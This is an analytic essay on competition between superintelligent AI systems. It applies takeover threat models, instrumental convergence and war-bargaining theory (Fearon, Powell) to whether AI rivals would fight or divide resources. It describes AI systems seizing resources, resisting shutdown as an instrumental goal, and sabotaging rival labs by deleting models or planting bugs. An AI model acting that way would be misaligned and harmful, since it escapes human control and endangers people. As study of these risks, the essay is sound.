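# Competition for resources between advanced AI systems, and whether a stalemate between them would be stable

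## The question and the terms it needs

A superintelligence is an AI system much more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Suppose two of them exist and have different goals. One tries to prove as many theorems as it can, and the other tries to fill space with living things. Each runs on about half of the world's computing power and could put the other half to use. Since the late 1990s, economists, philosophers and AI researchers have studied how such rivals would deal with one another and whether the result would last.

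The two systems have five options. They can go to war. They can arm and watch each other, in a stalemate that depends on how much an attacker would lose. They can negotiate a division, so that each keeps certain data centres, power plants or planets. They can form a federation, in which each keeps its own goals but both obey a shared institution that can enforce its rules. Or they can merge into one successor that pursues some combination of their goals.

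Two AI systems that each hold half of the hardware might go to war even though each could expect to end up with less. Suppose fighting would destroy a fifth of the hardware, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can then expect 40 per cent of the original total, compared with the 50 per cent it already holds. But many human wars have left both sides poorer, and a division that suits both systems today may not suit both once one of them has grown.

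Much of the vocabulary comes from three texts. The economist Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models a wave of interstellar colonisation where nobody can enforce property rights, so the fastest travellers come to occupy the frontier by selection. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) uses "singleton" to mean a world order with a single agency at the top, which could prevent such a race. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) also discusses the opposite case, the multipolar scenario, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 17* summarises as one where no single agent takes over the world.

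### One power or several

A singleton, in Bostrom's sense, is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, internal or external, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A lone AI in charge could be a singleton, but so could a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or even a universal moral code that its followers enforced on one another. A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach.

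Two of the five paths therefore lead to a singleton without any system losing a war. A merger leaves one system, and a federation with real enforcement powers is a single agency at the top, even if it contains many systems with their own goals.

Bostrom argues that a good singleton could solve coordination problems that independent powers may be unable to solve. The main argument against a singleton is that everything then depends on how one power turns out. When one state among many fails, its neighbours overtake it, some of its people emigrate, and better ideas come in from abroad. A bad singleton has no neighbours, and Bostrom thought that with good enough surveillance and security technology it might remain stable forever.

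A multipolar outcome is one in which several powerful actors shape the future and none can dictate to the rest. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that this would probably be safer for humanity. Suppose that each new superintelligence has a one-in-ten chance of having goals aligned with ours. If one system defeats all the others, there is a one-in-ten chance that the winner is aligned. If a large population of systems survives, about a tenth of them will be aligned, which may be enough for people to survive as junior partners in a coalition. This reasoning assumes that each system's alignment is independent of the others'. Systems trained in similar ways might all be aligned or all be misaligned, in which case having many of them would add little safety. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also concede that the advantage could vanish if the surviving systems keep fighting, because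 humanity may then end up as a "civilian casualty". Whether several AI systems are better for people than one therefore depends heavily on whether those systems would stay at peace.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let one actor overpower all the others. How large the lead must be depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might be insufficient now, and that domination may be much harder than threatening destruction. Even a monopoly on the best weapon may not be enough. In the discussion under Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one reader thought that the United States might have had a decisive advantage in 1945 if it had struck Soviet cities with its few atom bombs and quickly built more. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing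 a large part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it.

A stalemate here means a state in which no rival expects to gain by attacking, so the division of resources stays roughly the same. It doesn't require goodwill or equal shares. Suppose one system has a tenth of the world's computing power and another has the rest. They are in a stalemate as long as the larger system would lose more than it gained by conquering the smaller one, and the smaller one would gain nothing by striking first.

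Such a stalemate is stable if it survives shocks such as growth, new technology, errors and changes of coalition. Let Δ be an AI system's incentive to seize power, which is positive when confrontation is better for the system than peace. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) conjectures that lasting peace probably requires Δ to be negative for every advanced system, and that with even one exception, every equilibrium involves some conflict. Suppose there are ten systems, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance per decade of coming to expect a gain from attacking. The probability that none does is 90 per cent over one decade but only 37 per cent over ten. Some conflict need not mean collapse, since the other nine may be able to contain an attacker.

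### Why unlike goals lead to the same resources

The goals of the theorem-prover and the gardener don't conflict, but both systems need matter, energy and computing power, and whatever one uses is unavailable to the other. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same means because some means serve almost any goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) says these means include self-preservation, protecting one's goals from tampering, better reasoning, better technology and acquiring resources.

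A modest goal can still give a system reason to keep acquiring resources. Bostrom gives the example of a system whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, and then to check again. Each check gains it less than the last, but it keeps going if it gives up nothing to get the resources and has no better use for them. A system that cares only about its home planet also has a reason to harvest other stars, because it could use those resources to make better plans for the planet and build stronger defences around it. Impatience doesn't remove the incentive either, because an agent that discounts the future discounts the resources needed to launch a later space probe as well as the probe's yield.

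All this applies best to a system without rivals. Bostrom added that agents competing with others of similar power may often find that acquiring more resources is not worthwhile, and that the possibility of other superintelligences complicates the reasoning "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend".

The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats an agent as more powerful the wider the range of outcomes, or of gambles over outcomes, that it can bring about. An agent with randomly drawn goals never does worse by choosing an option that contains everything another option offers plus more. Many pairs of options, however, can't be ranked this way. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves an equal chance of each of the other nine. The second lets it raise one outcome's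 chance to 3/12 and leaves each of the others at 1/12. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster is certain to get an acceptable outcome under the first option, but has only an 11/12 chance under the second. An agent that wants one particular outcome has a 1/9 chance of getting it under the first option and a 1/4 chance under the second. Which option gives more useful power therefore depends on how many of the outcomes the agent would accept.

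So if the two systems have half the world each, a system that mainly needs protection against a few disasters could be content with its half and a good defence, but one that values only a universe made wholly to its own design could not. Tarsney also finds that near-absolute power would tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, but that this may predict little about their behaviour in a crowded multipolar world, where such power is out of reach and pursuing it is dangerous. If so, the temptation to attack should grow as total victory starts to look possible.

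An agent can seek power without taking it from another. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together who all like the same toppings and would accept any suggestion, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. When two agents want different things and neither will defer, one has the power to get its way only if the other cannot stop it.

In a small simulation, Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, produced this kind of rivalry between two agents with unrelated goals. The agents moved about a maze of 31 cells, with rewards drawn independently. Harris trained the first agent, froze its behaviour, and trained the second against it, then calculated how much future reward each could expect from every position, averaged over many possible goals. Positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other. Harris then barred the agents from sharing a cell. With short planning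 horizons, this weakened the rivalry, because both agents did better by keeping their distance. With long horizons, it strengthened the rivalry, and the second agent's best positions were those from which it could trap the first in a dead end. Harris presents these findings as existence proofs from a handful of examples. The agents were also unequal, since the second learned while the first's behaviour stayed fixed, whereas two superintelligences of similar ability would each adapt to the other.

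*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), raises a more basic objection. The fact that something would be useful to an agent does not show that the agent will pursue it, let alone sacrifice everything else for it. For example, money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad, who also cares about fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law, would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it. Thorstad argues that neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems establish that AI agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree.

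Thorstad's objection concerns the disempowerment of humanity. Applied to two AI systems, it weakens the case for war more than the case for rivalry, because rivalry requires only that each system prefer a larger share of the resources. Two shops on one street, for example, can compete for the same customers without violence. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow likewise works with randomly selected desires and finds a bias towards choices that leave less up to chance. It is hard to tell whether this bias would push a superintelligence towards war or away from it, since fighting a rival and living beside one with other plans are both risky.

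### AI systems, and the states and firms that use them

Much writing on AI and conflict concerns a different contest, in which governments or companies compete for AI or use it as a weapon. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), for example, warns that an AI race between the United States and China would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to escalate into war. In the opening case, nobody commands the two systems, and they act on their own goals. A contest between governments or companies may turn into one between AI systems. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, presents a scenario that starts with a race between companies, in which two firms trail the leader by one month.

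Scholars developed the theory of war for states, but much of it rests only on what each side stands to gain or lose, and those arguments also apply to AI systems. For example, if one side would gain from a surprise attack, the other is in danger whether it is a government or an AI system.

Arguments about caution apply less well to AI systems. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that many of the factors that keep humans from exploiting a decisive advantage do not apply to artificial systems. For example, people are wary of staking everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. The opening case gives a rough measure of the difference this makes when one side holds half of the hardware and expects a war to destroy a fifth of the total. A system that values resources in proportion to their quantity would expect to gain by attacking if its chance of victory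 exceeded 62.5 per cent (0.5 divided by 0.8). A government whose benefit grows only with the square root of its resources would need a chance of 79 per cent. An AI system could just as easily have the second attitude as the first, so the comparison is a reason to ask about its goals and does not prove that it would be more willing to attack.

Governments also fear a superintelligence with the wrong goals, a fear that AI systems would only partly share. In the model of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a country's choice depends on whether the potential harm from such a system outweighs the expected gain from racing. If it does, self-interest can favour a moratorium. A superintelligence that acts for itself faces the same risk only when it builds a successor that might not share its goals. It may also be able to do things that no government can, such as let a rival inspect its code.

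### What could go badly

Four outcomes of such a rivalry would be bad by most people's standards. The most obvious is a destructive war, which could kill many people even if nobody targeted them.

Rivals who never fight may still waste the resources they compete for. Bostrom points out that arms races are costly even when no war follows, and worries that a race to colonise space would use up much of what the colonists set out to gain.

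Competition could also eliminate values that divert resources from growth. A system that spends a tenth of its income on art or on caring for people has less left for growth than one that spends nothing on either, and if they compete for long enough, that difference might determine which one survives.

Finally, the rivals might settle into a permanent division that leaves people out. *Superintelligence 17* covers a chapter of Bostrom's book that describes an economy with cheap machine substitutes for workers, little regulation and well-protected property. Capital earns all the income, wages may fall below what a human needs to live, and people who own nothing depend on charity or redistribution. If AI systems divided the world's resources under such conditions, a stalemate stable enough to rule out war could also exclude people permanently.

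## When one system pulls ahead and when several stay level

A stalemate requires at least two systems to survive the period in which superintelligence first appears. If the first superintelligent system gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it, no rival will be left to fight or bargain with. Whether that happens depends on how long the leader's head start is, how fast it improves itself, whether its gains shrink or grow over time, and how long it needs to turn a lead into dominance.

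### What a head start is worth

Suppose two systems follow the same path, one of them L months behind the other, and capability doubles every T months. After t months the leader has 2^(t/T) times its starting capability. The follower has what the leader had L months earlier, which is 2^((t − L)/T) times that same starting capability. The leader is therefore 2^(L/T) times as capable as the follower.

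| Capability doubles every | One-month lead | Three-month lead | One-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| year | 1.06 | 1.19 | 2 |
| three months | 1.26 | 2 | 16 |
| month | 2 | 8 | 4,096 |
| week | about 20 | about 8,000 | over 10^15 |

A three-month lead makes the leader 19 per cent more capable than its rival if capability doubles every year, and about 8,000 times more capable if it doubles every week. For a given lead, halving the doubling time squares the ratio of the leader's capability to its rival's.

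The ratio stays constant only as long as the doubling time does. If returns diminish so that a system with four times the capability adds only twice as much each month, capability grows with the square of time. If both systems start from almost nothing, a leader with a three-month head start is four times as capable as the follower six months after the leader starts, 1.8 times after a year and only 1.1 times after five years.

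Now suppose that a system with twice the capability adds four times as much capability each month. Mathematically, its capability would become infinite on a fixed date. A leader three months ahead is 1.25 times as capable as the follower a year before the leader's date, twice as capable three months before it, and 14 times as capable one week before it. Physical limits would stop the growth at some point, but perhaps too late to help the follower.

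Nobody knows which of these curves self-improvement would follow. Experience with current AI suggests diminishing returns, since each further cut in a model's prediction errors requires multiplying the resources used. Rounds of improvement are also slow. According to gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months. If a round takes four months and triples capability, a system three months ahead is three times as capable as its rival for three months, then level with it for one month until the leader's next round finishes. Doubling every week would require a faster method, such as learning new skills without retraining. It would also have to come mostly from better software, because chip factories and power stations take years to build.

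A more capable system can gain control over its rivals only by acting against them before they catch up. Breaking into a rival laboratory's computers might take days or weeks, and the intruder could then delete the rival model or plant small bugs that spoil its training. Winning political influence, or earning enough money to outbid everyone else for chips, would probably take years, so a three-month lead may be long enough only for sabotage.

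Rivals can also combine against a leader. If capabilities add up, three systems together outmatch a leader twice as capable as each of them, and it takes nine to outmatch a leader eight times as capable. But the coalition must form in time, and its members must trust one another enough to act.

Even without a sudden breakaway, a small advantage can compound. Suppose one system starts with 55 per cent of the world's resources and grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other starts with 45 per cent and grows by 8 per cent. After fifty years the larger has about three times as much as the smaller. Human empires and companies tend to suffer from internal rivalry and poor communication as they expand, but copies of a single AI system might share goals and exchange information much faster than people. The smaller system may expect to fall further behind, which would give it a reason to fight early.

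### The polarity problem

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call the task of estimating how likely a single winner is the "polarity problem", and they reduce it to four lengths of time. Lag time is how far the second system starts behind the first. Takeoff time runs from a system's creation until it is freely pursuing its goals and can plan an attack or a defence. Attack time and defence time are how long it then takes to prepare each one. An attack permanently disempowers any rival that has not completed a defence, but fails against one that has.

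The leader can attack once its takeoff time and attack time have passed. The second system is safe once the lag time, its own takeoff time and its defence time have passed. If takeoff takes equally long for both, it drops out of the comparison, and the leader wins if

attack time < lag time + defence time.

Suppose the lag is 90 days, an attack takes 120 days to prepare and a defence takes 20. The second system's defence is ready after 110 days, ten days before the attack, so the outcome is multipolar.

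The speed of growth mattered a lot in the table, but takeoff time makes no difference here. However, more advanced systems would probably prepare attacks and defences faster, while the lag stays the same. If both preparations take half as long in the example, the attack comes after 60 days and the defence after 100, so the leader wins. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also accept that the shape of takeoff matters if an attack is not certain to succeed.

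The leader is certain to win in this model if the lag is longer than the attack time, or if a defence takes longer to prepare than an attack. Someone who expects a lag of months, and attack and defence times of days, might therefore put the probability of a single winner at 92 per cent or more. With an average lag of 15 days, an attack time of 30, a defence time of 3 and modest uncertainty about each, the probability is about 0.3 per cent. The forecast is therefore very sensitive to guesses about timing.

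A leader that could win might still choose not to attack. Suppose it values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 50. It gains by attacking if its chance of success exceeds 20 per cent. If a failed attack is worth 0, because the victim retaliates or cuts off trade, the chance must exceed 60 per cent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that leaders will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty. They assume that a failed attack leaves the leader about as well off as a successful defence would, which is doubtful if the victim can strike back hard.

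Uncertainty about who is ahead makes attacks less attractive. A system might know that six months separate it from its rival and still give itself only an even chance of being the leader. If it is behind, its rival may strike while it prepares to attack, so defence is the safer investment. Additional rivals have a similar effect, because a system seeking sole control has to defeat all of them. If it has a 92 per cent chance of defeating each rival and the outcomes are independent, it has a 66 per cent chance of defeating all five of five rivals and a 43 per cent chance of defeating all ten of ten.

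The model leaves out bargaining. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this by arguing that a leader would still gain from attacking after its rival had made concessions, so the rival has no reason to make any. They accept that large gains from trade could change this. The model also covers only a single encounter, so it cannot show whether a multipolar outcome would last or whether the survivors would later merge.

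### Whether more systems are safer

A large population of systems adds less safety the more closely their chances of being aligned are linked. If twenty systems each have the one-in-ten chance that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine, and those chances are independent, the probability that at least one is aligned is 88 per cent. If all twenty depend on one training method that either works or fails, the probability is 10 per cent, the same as for a singleton. Someone who thinks these two situations equally likely should put the probability at 49 per cent.

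Whether one system is aligned is probably linked to whether others are, because developers borrow one another's methods and train on much of the same data. Alignment may also turn out to be so hard that almost everyone fails, or easy enough that most succeed. More variety among systems would weaken this link, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that it could also make it harder to use the same alignment strategy on different systems.

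Having many independent systems can be worse for people than having one. Suppose people survive only if at least a fifth of the systems are aligned, and each system has a one-in-ten chance of being aligned. With a hundred independent systems, the probability that twenty or more are aligned is about 0.2 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single system. Much therefore depends on how small an aligned minority could be and still protect people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare humanity to small states that gain influence by joining coalitions, but small states usually have something their partners want, such as territory or a vote.

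*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* gives one person's guesses at the odds in a related contest between nuclear-armed states. It gives the leading project a two-thirds chance of trying for a unipolar outcome and a one-third chance of trying for a multipolar one. It estimates that a quarter of the unipolar attempts and three-quarters of the multipolar attempts would avoid existential catastrophe. The overall chances are therefore about 17 per cent for a successful unipolar outcome, 25 per cent for a successful multipolar one and 58 per cent for catastrophe. The multipolar category includes a single superintelligence that several states build together, which could count as a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

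### How far apart developers are now

The gaps between today's developers give a rough idea of how long a head start might be. The easiest to measure is the gap between closed models, which customers can use but not download, and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. For each major open-weight release, the engineer Sebastian Raschka checked how much earlier a closed model had reached the same score. Most open-weight models were two to six months behind, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind at its release. By 3 December 2026 it was still the best open-weight model, and the gap had grown to 93 days. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

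Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The estimate is based on the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. This length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. A 4.4-month lag therefore means that closed models can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months.

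Mozilla campaigns for open models, however, and public tests may overstate their abilities. *How far behind are open models?* finds that open models trail closed ones by four to six months on public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions are unpublished. The leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, says open models are in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

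A system two or three times as capable as its rival is far from dominant. But if capability doubled every week, a four-month lead would make the leader more than 100,000 times as capable. So a race that is close today may not stay close, especially if progress is speeding up.

Some measurements suggest that AI progress is accelerating. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before its developers train it further for particular uses. Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), which uses data from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. Their organisation, METR, which evaluates AI systems, also found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (the range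 was roughly 1.3 to 3 times), according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that about 80 per cent of the acceleration could be due to greater use of AI in research and development.

Whether the leader keeps pulling further ahead depends on whether followers speed up too. With a three-month lead and a doubling time of 5.5 months, the ratio of leader to follower is about 1.5. If every developer moves twice as fast, the ratio rises to 2.1 and stays there. If only the leader speeds up, because nobody else can use its best model for research, the ratio grows about 4.5-fold each year.

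The acceleration may have more ordinary causes than self-improvement. OpenAI attributes its faster fall in loss mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. gw suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied the accumulated research and computing power all at once. That would produce a jump OpenAI could not easily repeat.

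Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. According to Kaplan's figures, as given in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on a capability index (137 against 149).

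Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic gives some reason to expect followers to catch up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. The lead changed hands over that period. The blogger suspects that both gains came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which reached Anthropic later. If so, OpenAI's apparent breakaway came from a technique that Anthropic had not yet adopted.

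The technologist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam doubts that a rapid takeoff is near. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he writes that the length of real research tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI, at an 80 per cent success rate, grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than prominent forecasts implied. The evidence as a whole fits a lead of months and doubling times of months, which would leave several developers within reach of one another. This could change, mainly because AI is playing a growing part in its own development.

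### The case for many systems

In *Plural AI*, Naam (2026) also argues for keeping power over AI dispersed, calling its concentration the greatest risk and comparing AI to the printing press rather than to nuclear weapons. Naam argues that several competing companies are safer than one laboratory, and that open-weight models make a monopoly even less likely. Developers could use their systems to check their competitors' systems, and broad access would help people secure their own software. Naam expects attackers to have the advantage in the near term and defenders in the long term.

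*Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that a single project could lock in its own values, attract ruthless people to its top positions and miss faults that many independent testers would find. Rival states might also attack the project before it could take over.

The obvious reply is that each additional system might be dangerous, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six releases of Firefox from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Defenders could use the same ability to find weaknesses, but they would also have to get fixes to users before anyone exploited those weaknesses.

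The disagreement is largely about how much harm one system can do while others resist it. If there are eleven equally powerful systems, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of being dangerous, and a single dangerous system can cause a catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe is 69 per cent. If a catastrophe requires a majority of the eleven to be dangerous, the probability is about 0.03 per cent. With a singleton that has the same one-in-ten chance of being dangerous, it is 10 per cent. Naam accepts that this matters and would reconsider the case for plural AI if a model could pose a material extinction risk by itself. Better defences would help the other ten systems contain a dangerous one, but it could use the same defences to stop them from disarming it.

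## Why rivals fight when both would gain from a deal

If several systems survive the arrival of superintelligence, they have to share the world's resources. As in the opening case, they might fight even though each could expect to end up with less than a deal would give it. Wars between states pose the same puzzle, since the two sides could in principle have agreed on the outcome beforehand and avoided the fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fail to reach such agreements.

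Fearon sets aside leaders who act irrationally and leaders who start wars in which others bear the losses. Both have mattered in human history. But a superintelligence that acts as a single agent bears its own losses, so it may fit the model better than a state does.

### The bargaining range

Suppose two rivals, A and B, are dividing resources worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and B wins everything with probability 1 − p. The fighting itself leaves A worse off by a and B worse off by b. A can therefore expect p − a from war, and B can expect 1 − p − b.

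Now suppose they consider a deal that gives A a share x. A prefers the deal to war if x is more than p − a. B keeps 1 − x, and prefers the deal if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − b, which means that x must be less than p + b. Both sides prefer the deal if

p − a < x < p + b.

The bargaining range is the set of divisions that both rivals prefer to war. Its width is a + b, the total value they would lose by fighting. If A's chance of winning is p = 0.6 and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, A expects 0.5 from war and B expects 0.3. Both do better with any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. The range exists however unequal the rivals are, as long as fighting destroys or uses up something of value.

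How much the losses from fighting matter to each side depends on what it could gain. For a system with little use for its rival's hardware, even light damage is large relative to the gain. The same damage matters less to a system that could put every extra chip to work.

The model also assumes that neither side likes to gamble. If both value resources by the square root of their quantity, they prefer a guaranteed half to an even chance of everything. With the same p, and a loss of 0.1 units of value for each side if they fight, the range widens to between 0.25 and 0.91. If they instead value resources by the square of their quantity, A wants at least 71 per cent and B at least 55 per cent, so no division satisfies both.

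Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests that developers try to make AI systems averse to risking resources. If a system valued a modest payment nearly as much as owning the world, it would cooperate if it thought payment was more likely than a successful rebellion. The method would fail with a system that was almost certain to win, but a system facing a rival of similar strength is rarely in that position.

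Some prizes are hard to divide, such as a throne or a holy site. Fearon doubts that this causes many wars, because the side that gives way can receive money or a concession elsewhere. The rivals can also draw lots, as Mafia families have done to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that the obstacle is instead the rivals' inability to make a binding promise. If one side would win an indivisible prize in war with probability 0.6, both sides would do better with a lottery that gives it the same chance and destroys nothing. Even rivals who enjoy gambling would prefer this lottery to war. But a deal to hold the lottery may fail because whoever loses the draw can still go to war.

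### Hidden strength and the motive to bluff

Rivals may fail to reach a deal because they disagree about who would win. Suppose A puts its chance of victory at 0.75, while B puts A's chance at 0.5. If each expects to lose 0.1 from the fighting itself, A wants at least 0.65 and B will concede at most 0.6. In general, no deal is possible if A's estimate of its own chance exceeds B's estimate of that chance by more than their combined losses from fighting, a + b.

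Two fully rational rivals with the same information would reach the same estimate of their chances in a war, so if they disagree, one must know something the other doesn't. They could avoid the war by sharing what they know, but each has reasons not to. A weak side gains by pretending to be strong, and a strong side that explains its advantage may lose it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50 per cent if it attacked at once. Japan knew more about both armies. Fearon points out that Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had announced how good its forces were, and that Japan could have ruined its plan by explaining how it intended to win.

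War can also follow when both sides agree about p but one hides how much it would suffer. Suppose p is 0.6 and A's cost is 0.1. A knows only that B's cost lies somewhere between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. A makes one demand, which B can accept or fight. If A demands 0.6, B always accepts. If A demands 0.6 + y, B fights whenever its cost is below y, which has probability 5y. A's expected payoff is then

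5y × 0.5 + (1 − 5y)(0.6 + y) = 0.6 + 0.5y − 5y².

A's expected payoff is highest at y = 0.05, so A demands 0.65 and accepts a 25 per cent risk of war. This raises its expected payoff only from 0.6 to 0.6125, which is a small average gain for a large risk.

B can't remove the risk by telling A that it is ready to fight. If A demanded less from any rival that said this, every B would say it, and A would learn nothing. Fearon proves that in this setting, announcements with no penalty for bluffing change neither A's demand nor the probability of war. In July 1914, Russia told Germany that it would not tolerate military action against Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

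A costly signal, such as building weapons or mobilising troops, is more convincing because a weak side would be less willing to send it. But many such signals also make war more likely.

Better information doesn't always prevent war. Powell observes that British leaders in 1939 grew more certain of what Hitler wanted, and therefore more certain that they would rather fight than grant it. Civil wars may also last for many years after each side has learned what the other can do. Hidden information explains such wars poorly, so Powell looks for an explanation in broken promises instead.

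### The advantage of striking first

A commitment problem arises when a deal would suit both sides but at least one of them would later gain by breaking it. Fearon compares the simplest case to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings often make cooperation possible, but they don't help here because the victim of the first betrayal may not survive to punish it.

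Suppose that A wins with probability F if it attacks first and with probability S if B does. A will keep to a division x only if x is at least F − a, and B will keep to it only if x is at most S + b. A division that neither side would break exists only if F − a is no more than S + b, or

F − S ≤ a + b.

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, are dividing a resource worth 1 to each of them. The winner of a war would take all of it, but each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. If A's chance of winning is 0.65 when it strikes first and 0.55 when B does, neither side would gain by attacking as long as A holds between 0.55 and 0.65 of the resource. If those chances are instead 0.75 and 0.45, no division removes both sides' reason to attack, because A would need at least 0.65 and B would accept A holding at most 0.55. Both would still prefer a 60–40 split to a war in which neither had the advantage of striking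 first, but neither could trust the other to respect the split, because each would gain by attacking first.

A weapon that only reduces an attacker's losses from fighting narrows the range of deals both sides would accept, but it doesn't create this problem. A weapon that makes total victory and total defeat both more likely, and draws less likely, may even make war less attractive to rivals who care most about survival.

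Fearon doubts that many human wars began because the advantage of striking first left no deal that both sides preferred to war. In 1914, European governments believed strongly in attacking first, yet they had been at peace with the same weapons until that summer. More often, the advantage narrows the range of deals both sides would accept, so a mistake or a bluff is more likely to lead to war. It's unclear how much this would reassure two superintelligences, whose weapons may be new to both.

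### When one side is growing stronger

A second commitment problem can arise without a surprise attack. In Powell's model, the resources yield 1 unit every period forever, and a unit received one period later counts only k times as much. A's chance of winning a war is p now and will be q from the next period on. The winner takes everything permanently, but war destroys a fraction d of all present and future resources.

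If B attacks now, it can expect

(1 − p)(1 − d) / (1 − k).

If B waits, the most it can receive in the present period is 1, which is everything. From the next period on, it must leave A at least q(1 − d) in each period, because A could expect that much from fighting. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + k[1 − q(1 − d)] / (1 − k).

Attacking is better than waiting if

kq − p > d / (1 − d).

With p = 0.5, q = 0.9 and k = 0.99, the left side is 0.391, so B attacks if war would destroy less than about 28 per cent of the resources.

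Suppose war would destroy 20 per cent. Each side can then expect 0.4 per period from fighting now, so both would prefer an equal split that lasted for ever. But once A is stronger, it can expect 0.72 from war and will no longer accept 0.5, so B would be left with 0.28. B attacks because it fears these peace terms and, as Fearon stresses, it need not expect A to attack it later.

This calculation assumes that both sides know exactly how much A will gain, and when. The 28 per cent figure also depends on B making the offers and so keeping whatever the rivals save by not fighting, which favours peace. If A sets the terms after its rise, as in Fearon's own version, B gets in each later period only what it could expect from war, (1 − q)(1 − d). B then attacks unless war would destroy about 97.5 per cent of everything.

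The speed of the change matters as well as its size. If A's chance rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in equal steps, one per period, and everything else stays the same, the model gives these results:

| Steps in A's rise | B attacks if war would destroy less than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 28% |
| 10 | 24% |
| 50 | 5% |
| 100 | B never attacks |

A can compensate B for keeping the peace by giving up its share while it is still weak. Ten periods are too short for this, because they account for only about a tenth of the value of the whole future, but a hundred are enough. Peace is safe, however much or little the rivals would lose by fighting, if A's chance of winning never grows by more than about 1 per cent of its current level per period, which is roughly the rate at which they discount the future. The shift would have to be much slower for two systems that care almost as much about the distant future as about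 the present.

A could also hand over assets. Fearon notes that a rising state may have reason to give up some of the sources of its new strength, and that European powers that gained territory were once expected to let their rivals make compensating gains. A rising AI system might transfer chips or power stations. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which concerns countries, considers another remedy, in which a country writes respect for other countries' sovereignty into the document that sets out how its AI should behave. It warns that present training methods sometimes fail to produce the intended behaviour, and that checking such a promise from outside raises unsolved technical problems.

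Some concessions themselves cause the shift in power that makes a deal hard to keep. In 1939, the Soviet Union demanded a few small islands in the Gulf of Finland. Finland refused, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Hardware poses this problem acutely because rivals who fight over a data centre can also use it to fight. Small transfers are less dangerous. In a model that Powell takes from Fearon, one side can give way bit by bit without a war if each transfer changes the odds of winning only slightly. Handing over a single mountain pass or chip factory might change them too much.

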